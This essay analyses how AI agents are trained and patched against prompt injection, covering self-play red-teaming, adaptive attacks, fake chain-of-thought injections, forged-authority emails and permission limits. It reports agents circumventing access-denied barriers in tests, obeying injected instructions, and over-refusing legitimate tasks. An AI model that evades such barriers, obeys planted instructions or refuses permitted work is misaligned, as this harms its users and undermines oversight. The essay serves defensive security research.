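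A fair ranking would give every model the same scenarios, tools and number of attempts, and would let the attacker adapt to each model separately. Replaying attacks developed against one model on all the others would favour the models that differ most from it. Benchmarks from companies that sell protection for agents can reveal useful examples, but these companies have an interest in showing that the models' own defences are inadequate, so their rankings deserve less weight than those from a well-documented test by a neutral group.

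### What the resistance costs

A model can become harder to hijack by doing less. OpenAI acknowledges this in its announcement of GPT-Red and reports that it tested for over-refusal and general ability. It found that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and concluded that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions. The announcement gives no scores for the over-refusal tests, so it is hard to judge how small a loss those tests could have detected.

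With a small model, He and colleagues found that narrow training on attacks can make an agent considerably less useful, but that a more elaborate method avoided nearly all of that loss.

OpenAI's headline injection scores don't show whether an agent that resisted an attack also finished the user's task. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 96.23% success rate as a defender against indirect injections, and the attack success rate is 3.77%. These add up to 100%, which implies that the defender gets credit whenever the attack fails, even if the agent abandons the user's task. During GPT-Red's self-play, by contrast, defenders had to finish the task to earn their reward. It would be more useful to report how often the agent obeyed the attacker, how often it stopped working, and how often it resisted and completed the task.

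The evidence about ordinary refusals is better. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary warnings. This makes it unlikely that Astra's robustness comes from a general habit of refusing. But these tests cover users' requests, and an agent could handle all of them well and still stop too readily when it finds something odd in a web page.

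GPT-6 Luna's results are less encouraging. OpenAI notes that some of its higher scores against jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The October version also had the highest rate of successful indirect injections in the table above, so a tendency to refuse users' requests evidently does not ensure that an agent will ignore a stranger's instructions in an email.

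Training against injections may also lead an agent to mistake an ordinary obstacle for an attack. OpenAI tests whether agents respect barriers such as an access-denied error or a notice that a content policy forbids an action. In the original version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%.

鲍 reports that, in the October card, GPT-6 Sol successfully evaded the restriction in 28% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna did so in 15.9%, compared with 27% for its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol's 34% cannot be compared with its earlier 64%, because OpenAI had updated the test and the October figure counts successful evasions. According to 鲍, OpenAI says its models are getting better at recognising tests and sometimes mistake obstacles in them for prompt injections, which makes the results a less reliable guide to behaviour outside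 tests.

This mistake is understandable because a genuine warning and an injection can both reach the agent as tool output. Suppose that, in the tax case, the mail system returns a notice that the company does not allow automated access to one folder. An agent that has learned to distrust unexpected instructions in tool output might dismiss the notice as an attack and look for another way into the folder. It would then break a real rule because of a habit meant to protect the user. An agent that instead treated the whole mailbox as hostile might give up on the summary.

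The published results do not show how often either error happens, or how much of it comes from adversarial training. The artificial setting may contribute, since signs of a test could make a model more likely to treat a strange notice as a trick. Researchers could measure both errors by placing genuine and injected warnings in the same tasks, then counting how many injections the agent obeys and how many genuine warnings it ignores.

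## Why training cannot guarantee that an agent is safe

Adversarial training has made hijacking much rarer, but it cannot guarantee that an agent is safe. A guarantee would have to cover every injection an attacker could write, and tests try only some of them. Agents have to use text that strangers write, and attackers can study a model after its release. Training prepares the model mainly for the kinds of attack its designers had in mind.

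### What a failed attack proves

GPT-Red can show that an agent is vulnerable by hijacking it, but it cannot show that the agent is safe, because it may miss a working injection in its limited number of tries. Any one attacker's success rate is therefore only a lower bound on that of the best attacker the threat model allows. In the min-max formula for adversarial training, the loss a learned attacker causes can likewise be lower than the maximum loss. Ordinary users may be much safer than in the worst case, since most people who plant injections are probably less skilled than GPT-Red.

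More testing with one attacker reduces uncertainty only about that attacker. If an attacker makes n independent attempts and all of them fail, its true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 failures, GPT-Red's rate would be below 0.03%, but that limit would not apply to an attacker who writes in a way GPT-Red never does. Nobody can test every text either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token texts, each about the length of a short email.

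An agent's measured failure rate can be far below its worst case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tasks that only allowed it to read, such as summarising messages. With a fixed set of emails, the assistant wrongly sent a message in 0.67% of cases. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the attacker in 150 scenarios, with three runs of up to 15 attempts in each, the attack success rate rose to 96.7%.

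The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so the ability to revise its emails explains only part of the increase. The attacker also concentrated on the assistant's inability to check claims about what its user had authorised, a weakness that the fixed emails had barely exploited. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and only had to get a message sent, so 96.7% is not an estimate of how often criminals would steal documents. But a developer who stopped after the first test would have reported a failure rate below 1%.

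Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between automated and human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. They conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it is robust. Resisting a strong attacker is still worthwhile, because a model that fails to do so is certainly unsafe.

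### Why an agent cannot ignore outside text

Developers would not need to test every attack if they had a rule that worked on any text. Parameterised queries are such a rule for SQL injection. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent solution. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over data, mark the data or try to detect attacks. In his view, all of these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one.

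David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks organisations will have to manage the remaining risk. David C also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

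SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software, and this time there may be no complete fix.

Training can give a model a quite strong boundary even though none is built in, as GPT-5.6's low failure rates show. But even a model that always correctly identified which words came from a stranger would have to decide which of them to act on. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a service that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. The request comes from outside, but an agent that ignores it cannot finish the task.

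Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a harder example. An email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. This is a claim rather than an instruction, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the claim is true. They prove that an agent that cannot check such a claim faces an unavoidable trade-off. Suppose a genuine approval and a forged one look exactly the same to the agent. It must then act with the same probability p in both cases, so

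$$P(\text{obeys the forgery})+P(\text{refuses the genuine request})=p+(1-p)=1$$

An agent that refuses 99% of these forgeries also refuses 99% of the genuine requests. Training can change p, but it cannot make the agent both obey fewer forgeries and refuse fewer genuine requests.

The best value of p depends on the stakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is forged, and an agent gains 1 point for paying a genuine refund and loses 500 for paying a forged one. Over 1,000 requests, an agent that always pays scores 499 points and one that always refuses scores 0, so it is better to pay every request, including the forged one. If paying a forged refund lost 5,000 points instead, it would be better to refuse every request, even though 999 of them are genuine. An agent can therefore remain somewhat vulnerable even after training has worked perfectly.

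Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases always exist. An agent might tell cases apart by verifying a digital signature, looking up the approval in the company's records or asking the user. But each check covers only some claims, and asking the user makes the agent less autonomous. An agent can also avoid some failures despite the trade-off. In the tax case, the user asked for a summary, so the agent does not need to forward anything, whatever the email claims. The assistant's task in their experiment also required only reading, so better judgement could have prevented many of its failures.

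Training against injections does not necessarily teach a model to judge what its user has permitted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, with a version that SecAlign training had made more resistant to injection. When the user had allowed the assistant only to read, and an email said the assistant was authorised to reply, the original model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and the trained one in 88.2%. Yet neither model obeyed any of 4,300 more conventional injections. SecAlign does not use reinforcement learning against an automated attacker, so GPT-5.6 may not share this weakness.

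Separate detectors had difficulty with the same emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote the emails in pairs that differed in one clause, which claimed authority in one version and made a neutral request in the other. They measured the probability that a detector would rate a random email of the first kind as more suspicious than one of the second. Guessing gives 0.5, and two detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was hard for the detectors because they never saw what the user had allowed, which often determines whether a request is acceptable.

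Clearer instructions from the user can help. In another experiment, a colleague's email contained a request the user had authorised and another, to contact an outsider, that the user had not. Although there was no attacker, the agent contacted the outsider in 65% of scenarios when it ran on GPT-5.2, 34% on GPT-5.4 and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user explicitly required approval for outside messages, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. But users cannot anticipate every situation, and a rule that is too broad will block useful work.

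Formal proofs of security exist for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) provides a framework for such proofs, but it excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, such as the one in the tax case.

### Attackers adapt after the defence is fixed

Once a laboratory releases a model, attackers can study it until the next update. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, takes its title from this advantage. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks.

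All of their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, runs it against the defence, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. Depending on the attack, the proposals came from calculations on the model's weights, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or people. More than 500 people took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, and checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude scoring errors.

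| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against the others |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard, over 90% against the others |
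| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case; 95% against MELON when the attacker knew its design, 76% otherwise |

In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had succeeded at rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks on AgentDojo. The percentages in the table come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences, but they show that how well a defence stops old attacks is a poor guide to how well it stops new ones.

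These results predate GPT-Red by nine months, and none of the 12 defences trained an agent through self-play against a learning attacker. Wallace and colleagues cite the results to explain why models trained on limited collections of attacks remain vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues also make an exception that favours OpenAI's approach. They write that training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when researchers optimised the attacks during training, and even then only against the kinds of attack they used.

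GPT-Red's self-play meets that condition. The production model GPT-5.6 meets it only partly, because it trained on a fixed set of GPT-Red's injections. Those injections were much stronger and more varied than the examples used to train StruQ models, so GPT-5.6 is probably much harder to break. But it may not have all the benefits of training against an attacker that keeps adapting.

Data Sentinel is a partial counterexample to the idea that such training is enough. Its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective to prepare it for adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it every time. Because it is a single detector from a much smaller project, its failure is only weak evidence about GPT-5.6.

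A laboratory that runs adaptive attacks before release, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, may still miss an attack that an outsider finds. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences for machine-learning models, although the defences' developers had already attempted adaptive tests. Developers tend to test for weaknesses they can imagine, which are often the ones they designed the defence to remove.

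Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not measure what each attack would cost. A defence that failed their tests may therefore still stop criminals with less time, money or skill. They think detectors are useful for this purpose, although they broke all four that they tested.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Training can also leave gaps because its designers have to decide what the attacker may do. GPT-Red normally changes one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Its training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks is more limited, and Wallace and colleagues plan to extend it. In the tax case, an attacker who sends two emails, each harmless on its own, would fall outside the usual threat model. An agent that resisted every attack contained in a single email could still fail to resist the pair.

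In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how much protection carries over to attacks of a different form. Their method, Self-RedTeam, trains small open models through self-play on single-message jailbreaks. They then tested three Qwen2.5 models against two automated attackers. PAIR refines a single message, while X-Teaming spreads its request over several turns.

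| Model size | PAIR, before and after training | X-Teaming, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% |

The training reduced PAIR's success rate by 39% to 51% and X-Teaming's by only 9% to 30%, though the two rates are not directly comparable. The X-Teaming test used 50 harmful requests, so the improvement for the middle model is only about four requests. Training on single messages probably gives some protection against longer attacks, but much less than against attacks of the same form.

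Developers can widen the threat model to include a missing attack only after someone has thought of it. They then have to build scenarios for it and use computing power to train on them. Each new feature of an agent may also give attackers another way to attack it.

### How small rates add up

A very low failure rate might seem good enough without a guarantee. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one attempt in 2,000. If an attacker made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate, the probability of at least one success would be

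$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39$$

The attacker would therefore have a 39% chance of success, rising to 50% after about 1,400 attempts. Across all users, a million exposures at the same rate would produce 500 successful attacks on average. Indirect injection, which matters more for an agent that reads email, succeeds more often against the same model.

To have less than a 1% chance of failing at least once in a million independent attacks, an agent would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million test attacks without a failure, and the result would apply only to the attacker used in the test.

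Real attempts are not independent, so repeating a failed injection is less likely to succeed than the formula suggests. Success rates also vary by scenario. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed in one scenario out of 100 and none succeed in the other 99. The average rate is still 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 1% chance of producing a success, because the attacker has probably chosen a scenario where no attack works. An attacker who can identify the weak scenario, however, has a 95% chance of success within about 60 attempts.

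Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which the attacker model uses the defender's earlier responses to change its approach. The attacker succeeded on its first turn at most 1% of the time, so a test limited to single attempts would have made these agents look almost perfectly secure.

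An attacker can do this learning out of the victim's sight. GPT-Red developed its attacks on the vending-machine agent in a simulation before using them on the real one. A criminal could practise on an agent in their own account and send the victim only the finished injection. Attacks that succeed against one model can also work against others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails their attacker had written for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on other models. The emails' success rate was 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

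The figure of 500 successes in a million exposures therefore holds only if the injections are as effective, on average, as GPT-Red's attempts, many of which were only drafts. If strangers send crude commands, almost none may work. If one person finds a reliable injection and thousands of others copy it, there could be hundreds of thousands of successes, perhaps after months with hardly any. The simple calculation overstates the danger from someone who keeps repeating one trick, but it understates the danger from attackers who adapt and share what works, and a security guarantee would have to cover those attackers.

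### A theorem about self-play

Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches a particular endpoint, the defender is safe against every attack in the game, including attacks that never appeared in training. This result seems to contradict everything above.

In their game, the attacker writes a prompt a and the defender gives an answer d. A reward model then assigns a score r(a, d) between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. The defender wants a high score and the attacker wants a low one:

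$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(a,d)\right]$$

Here π_A and π_D are the two players' strategies, and E is the average score when they play. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The endpoint is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt still leads to an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send this prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1. Since the attacker cannot improve on its equilibrium strategy, the score at equilibrium must already be −1. But the defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing every prompt. Since the defender would gain by changing its strategy, this is not an equilibrium. Therefore, no prompt leads to an unsafe answer at equilibrium.

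This gives a good theoretical reason to train the attacker and defender together, but real training does not meet the theorem's conditions. Most importantly, nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly 100% of its own attacker's prompts by the end, but it was still vulnerable to other prompts. The trained Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak collection. That was better than the original model's 74.2% and the 50.5% for a comparable model trained on a fixed set of attacks.

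GPT-Red's game also has different rewards, which Wallace and colleagues describe as typically asymmetric because the defender has to finish the user's task as well as resist the attack. In the simplest scheme, where every reward is 0 or 1, an agent gets 0 both for leaking the tax documents and for refusing to open the mail, so it gains nothing by switching to refusal and the proof no longer works. A penalty for leaking would restore this step of the proof, but a harsh one could teach the agent to refuse too much.

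A useful model cannot refuse everything, so Liu and colleagues add the condition that the defender must not refuse harmless prompts. They argue that the theorem still holds, but their proof relies on a defender that refuses every prompt, which the new condition rules out. For jailbreaks, a defender that refuses only harmful prompts may repair the proof. This repair is harder for an agent that reads email, since a genuine approval and a forged one can look identical. In practice, Liu and colleagues enforce their conditions only through penalties in the reward, so the model can still break them.

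The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually generate answers partly at random. With random answers, the same argument shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. A defender could meet this condition by giving safe answers that score 1 half the time and unsafe answers that score −1 the other half.

An answer counts as safe if the reward model scores it as safe. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool automated judges, which are themselves machine-learning models. The theorem also does not cover attacks that build up over a conversation, because the game consists of one prompt and one answer.

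### OpenAI's position

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging. But OpenAI was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could materially reduce the risk over time and make attacks more difficult and costly. In July 2026, after the improvements in GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues still described robustness as far from solved.

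The evidence supports this position, at least in tests, where attack success rates have fallen a great deal. It is less clear how much the risk to users has fallen, because nobody has reliable figures for the number of real attacks. Success rates per attempt also do not show how much time and money an outsider needs to produce a working attack. Researchers could test OpenAI's claim more directly by measuring this with skilled attackers for each new model.

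OpenAI wants people to trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. This is a reasonable standard, since employers accept that careful employees sometimes fall for a scam. But a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. Millions of users can have agents that run on the same model, so an injection that reliably works on one agent is likely to work on many others until OpenAI changes the model or the protections around it.

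## What fast patch cycles add

Because so many agents run on the same model, a developer can also repair all of them with one update. OpenAI described its process for doing this, which it calls a rapid response loop, in its December 2025 post on the Atlas browser agent. The company hopes to find each new class of attack and ship an update to defend against it before criminals can make much use of it.

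### How the loop works

The loop begins when OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new class of injection that hijacks the current agent, or when the company notices outsiders using one. If the attack comes from outside, OpenAI imitates the technique internally to produce examples it can work with.

OpenAI then trains an updated agent against its best automated attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still succeed, since an agent learns little from an attack it always resists. Staff also use the traces of successful attacks to see where protections outside the model failed. They may improve a monitor, rewrite the safety instructions in the model's context or change another system-level safeguard. OpenAI ships the new model and safeguards and continues to search for attacks.

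OpenAI had just completed one such cycle when it published the post. Its attacker had found a new class of injections, and the company had responded with stronger safeguards and a retrained model, which all Atlas users already had. The post is good evidence that the loop can produce a fix, but it does not show how quickly the fix came or how well it worked, because it gives no date for the discovery and no success rates from before and after the update.

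### Quick fixes and retraining

Some fixes require no retraining. Gavish explains that Google keeps rules for its Workspace assistant in a central policy engine, such as which tools the assistant may use one after another and how it handles web addresses. Google can stop a known attack by changing a rule, for instance to block text that matches a certain pattern. Gavish calls these changes "point fixes" and says they take effect faster than an updated model. Google also rewrites the instructions for the language models in its defences.

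Retraining involves more steps. Google trains both Gemini and its detectors on variants of the new attack, keeping some variants back for testing. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence, to measure the difference. Gavish reports that a faster workflow has increased the production of synthetic data by 75%, but does not say how long a full cycle takes.

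Suppose many users receive the same malicious email asking for their tax documents. A rule that blocks its exact wording could stop that email quickly, but the attacker could get past the rule by rewording the email. Telling the agent never to forward tax documents would cover the reworded email too, if the agent obeyed, but it would also prevent the agent from sending the documents to the user's accountant. Retraining can teach the agent to tell these cases apart, at least when the user's request makes the difference clear. Quick fixes are therefore most useful for reducing the damage while the new model is in training.

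### Fake chain-of-thought, from discovery to fix

The best-documented case is fake chain-of-thought, OpenAI's name for a class of attacks in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered these attacks. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that they succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

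OpenAI brought the success rate down, apparently over several releases, by training successive models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. In one example from the GPT-Red paper, GPT-5.3-Codex still hands over a user's credentials after reading an injection that combines imitated reasoning with another trick. OpenAI has not published success rates for this class of attack on the models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, so it is unclear when most of the improvement came.

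Ye and colleagues found the same class of attack without OpenAI's resources. Two of the three researchers had no institutional affiliation, and their attacks didn't use the target's weights or refine the text over repeated attempts. In one test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload a secret file. Ordinary injections worked at most 2% of the time, except against one small model, where the rate was 26%. Adding imitated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model tested. If the test had used only ordinary injections, most of these agents would have appeared almost perfectly secure.

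Ye and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but two of them, Ye and Cui, had already presented the discovery in a public contest that OpenAI ran to find flaws in its model gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest opened on 5 August 2025 with a prize fund of $500,000. It drew more than 600 entries, and theirs was among those that earned a prize or an honourable mention, as Durner recounts in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Contestants in the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe used the same strategy.

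The GPT-Red paper describes the work by Ye and colleagues as concurrent but doesn't say when OpenAI made its own discovery. OpenAI may therefore have had only a short head start over outsiders, or none. Its private access to its models' reasoning probably gave it less of an advantage than usual, because anyone who runs gpt-oss-20b can see its full reasoning. Ye and Cui reported their findings, but a criminal with the same idea could have kept it secret and used it until OpenAI independently found and fixed the weakness.

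This is only one case, and OpenAI may have found other classes of attack long before anyone else. But it is worrying because the attack was so effective and several groups found it without a large reinforcement learning run.

### What determines the benefit

The benefit of a patch depends first on whether it reaches users before attackers start using the injection. Let t_a be the day attackers start and t_f the day the fix arrives. If agents read m of these injections a day and a share p of them succeed, the expected number of hijackings before the fix is

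$$N = m\,p\,\max(0,\; t_f-t_a)$$

Finding attacks early can matter more than fixing them quickly. Suppose that m is 100 and p is 95%. If a developer discovers the attack 30 days before criminals do and needs 20 days to fix it, no attacks succeed. If the fix takes 60 days, agents are exposed for 30 days and about 2,850 attacks succeed. A monitor that stopped 80% of the attacks during those 30 days would reduce the number to about 570. If the developer only learns of the attack after criminals have used it for 30 days, about 4,750 attacks succeed even if the fix takes only 20 days.

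The benefit also depends on how many users get the new version. If a share u of them have it, the average success rate is

$$u\,p_{\text{new}}+(1-u)\,p_{\text{old}}$$

OpenAI's figures for fake chain-of-thought attacks show a success rate of roughly 95% before the fix and 10% after it. At those rates, the average success rate is 52.5% when half of users have the new version and 18.5% when 90% do. In the second case, the 10% of users still on the old version suffer slightly more than half of the successful attacks. OpenAI can update everyone at once in a product it runs itself, such as the Atlas agent, but an outside business with its own agent built on an older model may take much longer to switch.

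A fix can also weaken something else. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that identifies which text came from a tool and one that has only memorised what attacks look like. They argue that current defences rely on memorisation, which makes patching a game of "whack-a-mole". Memorisation causes a further problem when attacks imitate the model's reasoning. If a model learns to discount text that resembles its own reasoning but can't tell where the text came from, it will discount its real reasoning too. It may then stop acting reliably on its own conclusions, and people who monitor its reasoning would learn less about what it will do.

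GPT-5.6 may have avoided this problem. In some of OpenAI's published examples, its reasoning attributes the suspicious instructions to a tool and dismisses them. But a model that had only memorised the pattern could produce the same reasoning. OpenAI's tests of general ability might not reveal that the model's reasoning had become a worse guide to its actions. Ye and colleagues suggest checking more directly, by using their classifier to test whether a defence changes how the model represents a text's source or only teaches it more attack patterns.

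Developers have to check for such side effects before they release a fix, which limits how fast they can safely patch. Early versions of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, became more likely to obey instructions in pasted text. A developer that tested only the attack it had just fixed would miss a problem like this.

### How long fixes take

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published how long it takes to fix an injection after discovering it. The fake chain-of-thought case gives only a rough idea. OpenAI reported the low rate for GPT-5.6 Sol about four months after the paper by Ye and colleagues and about 11 months after the contest opened. The fix could have taken less time, since earlier models may already have resisted most of these attacks, or more, since OpenAI may have known about this class of attack before the contest.

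En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a researcher's account of an AI worm that spreads through Word, reports that Microsoft received the details needed to reproduce the attack and 90 days' notice before publication. Two extensions lengthened this period to 144 days. That is the time to disclosure, and Microsoft may have protected users earlier. But the delay suggests that some injection problems take months to resolve, even when the developer has a working example from the start.

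New attacks can arrive much faster than that. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security*. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, and one method poisoned an agent's memory. That period may have been unusually busy, but it shows that a developer can have several weaknesses to fix at once.

### Attacks in actual use

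Evidence from 2026 shows that prompt injection attempts are increasing and that most are crude. Google ran the broadest search, using Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Google searched the pages for phrases common in injections, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

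The real injections were mostly pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions meant to guide AI readers or keep them away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few were attempts to steal data, and several sites contained instructions meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google considered the deletion attempt it examined unlikely to work and found little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

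The number of malicious injections Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute figures, so the absolute increase could be small. The search looked for familiar phrases and excluded emails and most social media, so it would have missed many of the attacks that a skilled criminal would choose. The search is good evidence that crude injections are spreading on the open web, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

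The security company Forcepoint also looked for injections on the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

Later reports describe attempts to steal money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. On 22 October 2026, another security company, Sublime Security, observed fraudulent email invoices for about $88,000. A human reader would have seen an ordinary invoice scam, but the invoices also contained hidden instructions for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) explains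 that the emails mostly went to financial controllers and appeared to come from the heads of their companies.

Zscaler and Sublime Security sell protection against attacks, so their findings are more useful as examples than as evidence of how common such attacks are. A hidden instruction also shows only that someone tried to hijack an agent, not that they succeeded.

Legitimate companies have used injections too. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and operating instructions. The company did this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. An agent that trusted text because it came from a well-known company would have been vulnerable.

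A developer can find many of these web injections by scanning public pages, then use them in its response loop. Injections in emails are harder to find because emails are private and an attacker may send them to only a few people. Patching therefore works better against attacks that many people copy than against an attacker who has found a powerful injection and uses it sparingly.

### Users whom patches don't protect

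A later patch does not help the first victims of an unknown attack. In the tax case, the attacker already has the documents, and updating the agent cannot get them back. If the agent also delivered a normal summary, the user may not notice the theft, so OpenAI may not hear about the attack until it has worked on many other people. Permission limits and confirmation requests can sometimes protect these users, because these measures can work even when nobody recognises the attack.

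Users whose agents run on older models also remain exposed after a developer fixes a new one. The developer can add monitors around the older models or stop offering them, but withdrawing them forces businesses to move to a model that may behave differently in their software.

A developer has even less control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that, after releasing the weights, the company cannot add protections or revoke access if attackers modify the models for harmful purposes. OpenAI also cannot force honest users to update, so even if it published improved weights, every existing copy would keep its weaknesses until its owner replaced it.

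In tests by Ye and colleagues, imitated reasoning got both gpt-oss models to comply with more than 80% of harmful requests. The smaller model can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many copies may be on computers OpenAI doesn't know about. OpenAI warns in the model card that developers may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its products. Developers would also have to update those safeguards as new attacks appear.

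## What restrictions on the agent's access and actions add

Limits on what an agent can do may protect users when training and patches fail. The expected loss from an injection is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{expected loss}=p\times H$$

Adversarial training lowers p, the probability that the injection hijacks the agent, while restricting the agent's access or actions lowers H, the average harm that a hijacked agent does.

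In the tax case, the user asked only for a summary, so the agent needs permission to read email but not to send it. If the developer withholds permission to send, the email program would reject any call a fooled agent makes to forward the documents. But if the agent can also open web pages, it could leak the documents' contents through the web addresses it requests, so the developer has to close both routes to prevent the loss.

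OpenAI analyses such cases in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as the inbox. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending email or following a link. The attacker needs both, so an agent with no sinks cannot leak the tax documents, although an injection may still make its summary wrong.

### Logged-out browsing and narrow permissions

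OpenAI recommends that people use the Atlas agent in logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require their accounts. A hijacked agent then can't steal private mail or spend from the user's accounts. But a logged-out agent can't do tasks that require an account, such as summarising the user's mail. For those tasks, OpenAI suggests logging in only to the sites the agent needs.

Google limits the agent in its Chrome browser site by site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two lists for each task: sites the agent may only read, and sites where it may also click and type. A separate component, which never sees untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant. An agent hijacked while shopping for a T-shirt could not then open the user's bank account, but if the component wrongly excludes a site, the user's task stalls. The first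 version of Chrome's system used only the second list.

Limiting which sites an agent can visit doesn't help when one site contains everything the attacker needs. An agent that summarises webmail has to click on messages, and the same site holds the tax documents and the button for forwarding them. A rule about individual actions can prevent this, but only if it is written correctly. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check on where an agent's tool calls send things. The check looked for fields with singular names such as "recipient", but the email tool in the AgentDojo benchmark calls its field "recipients".

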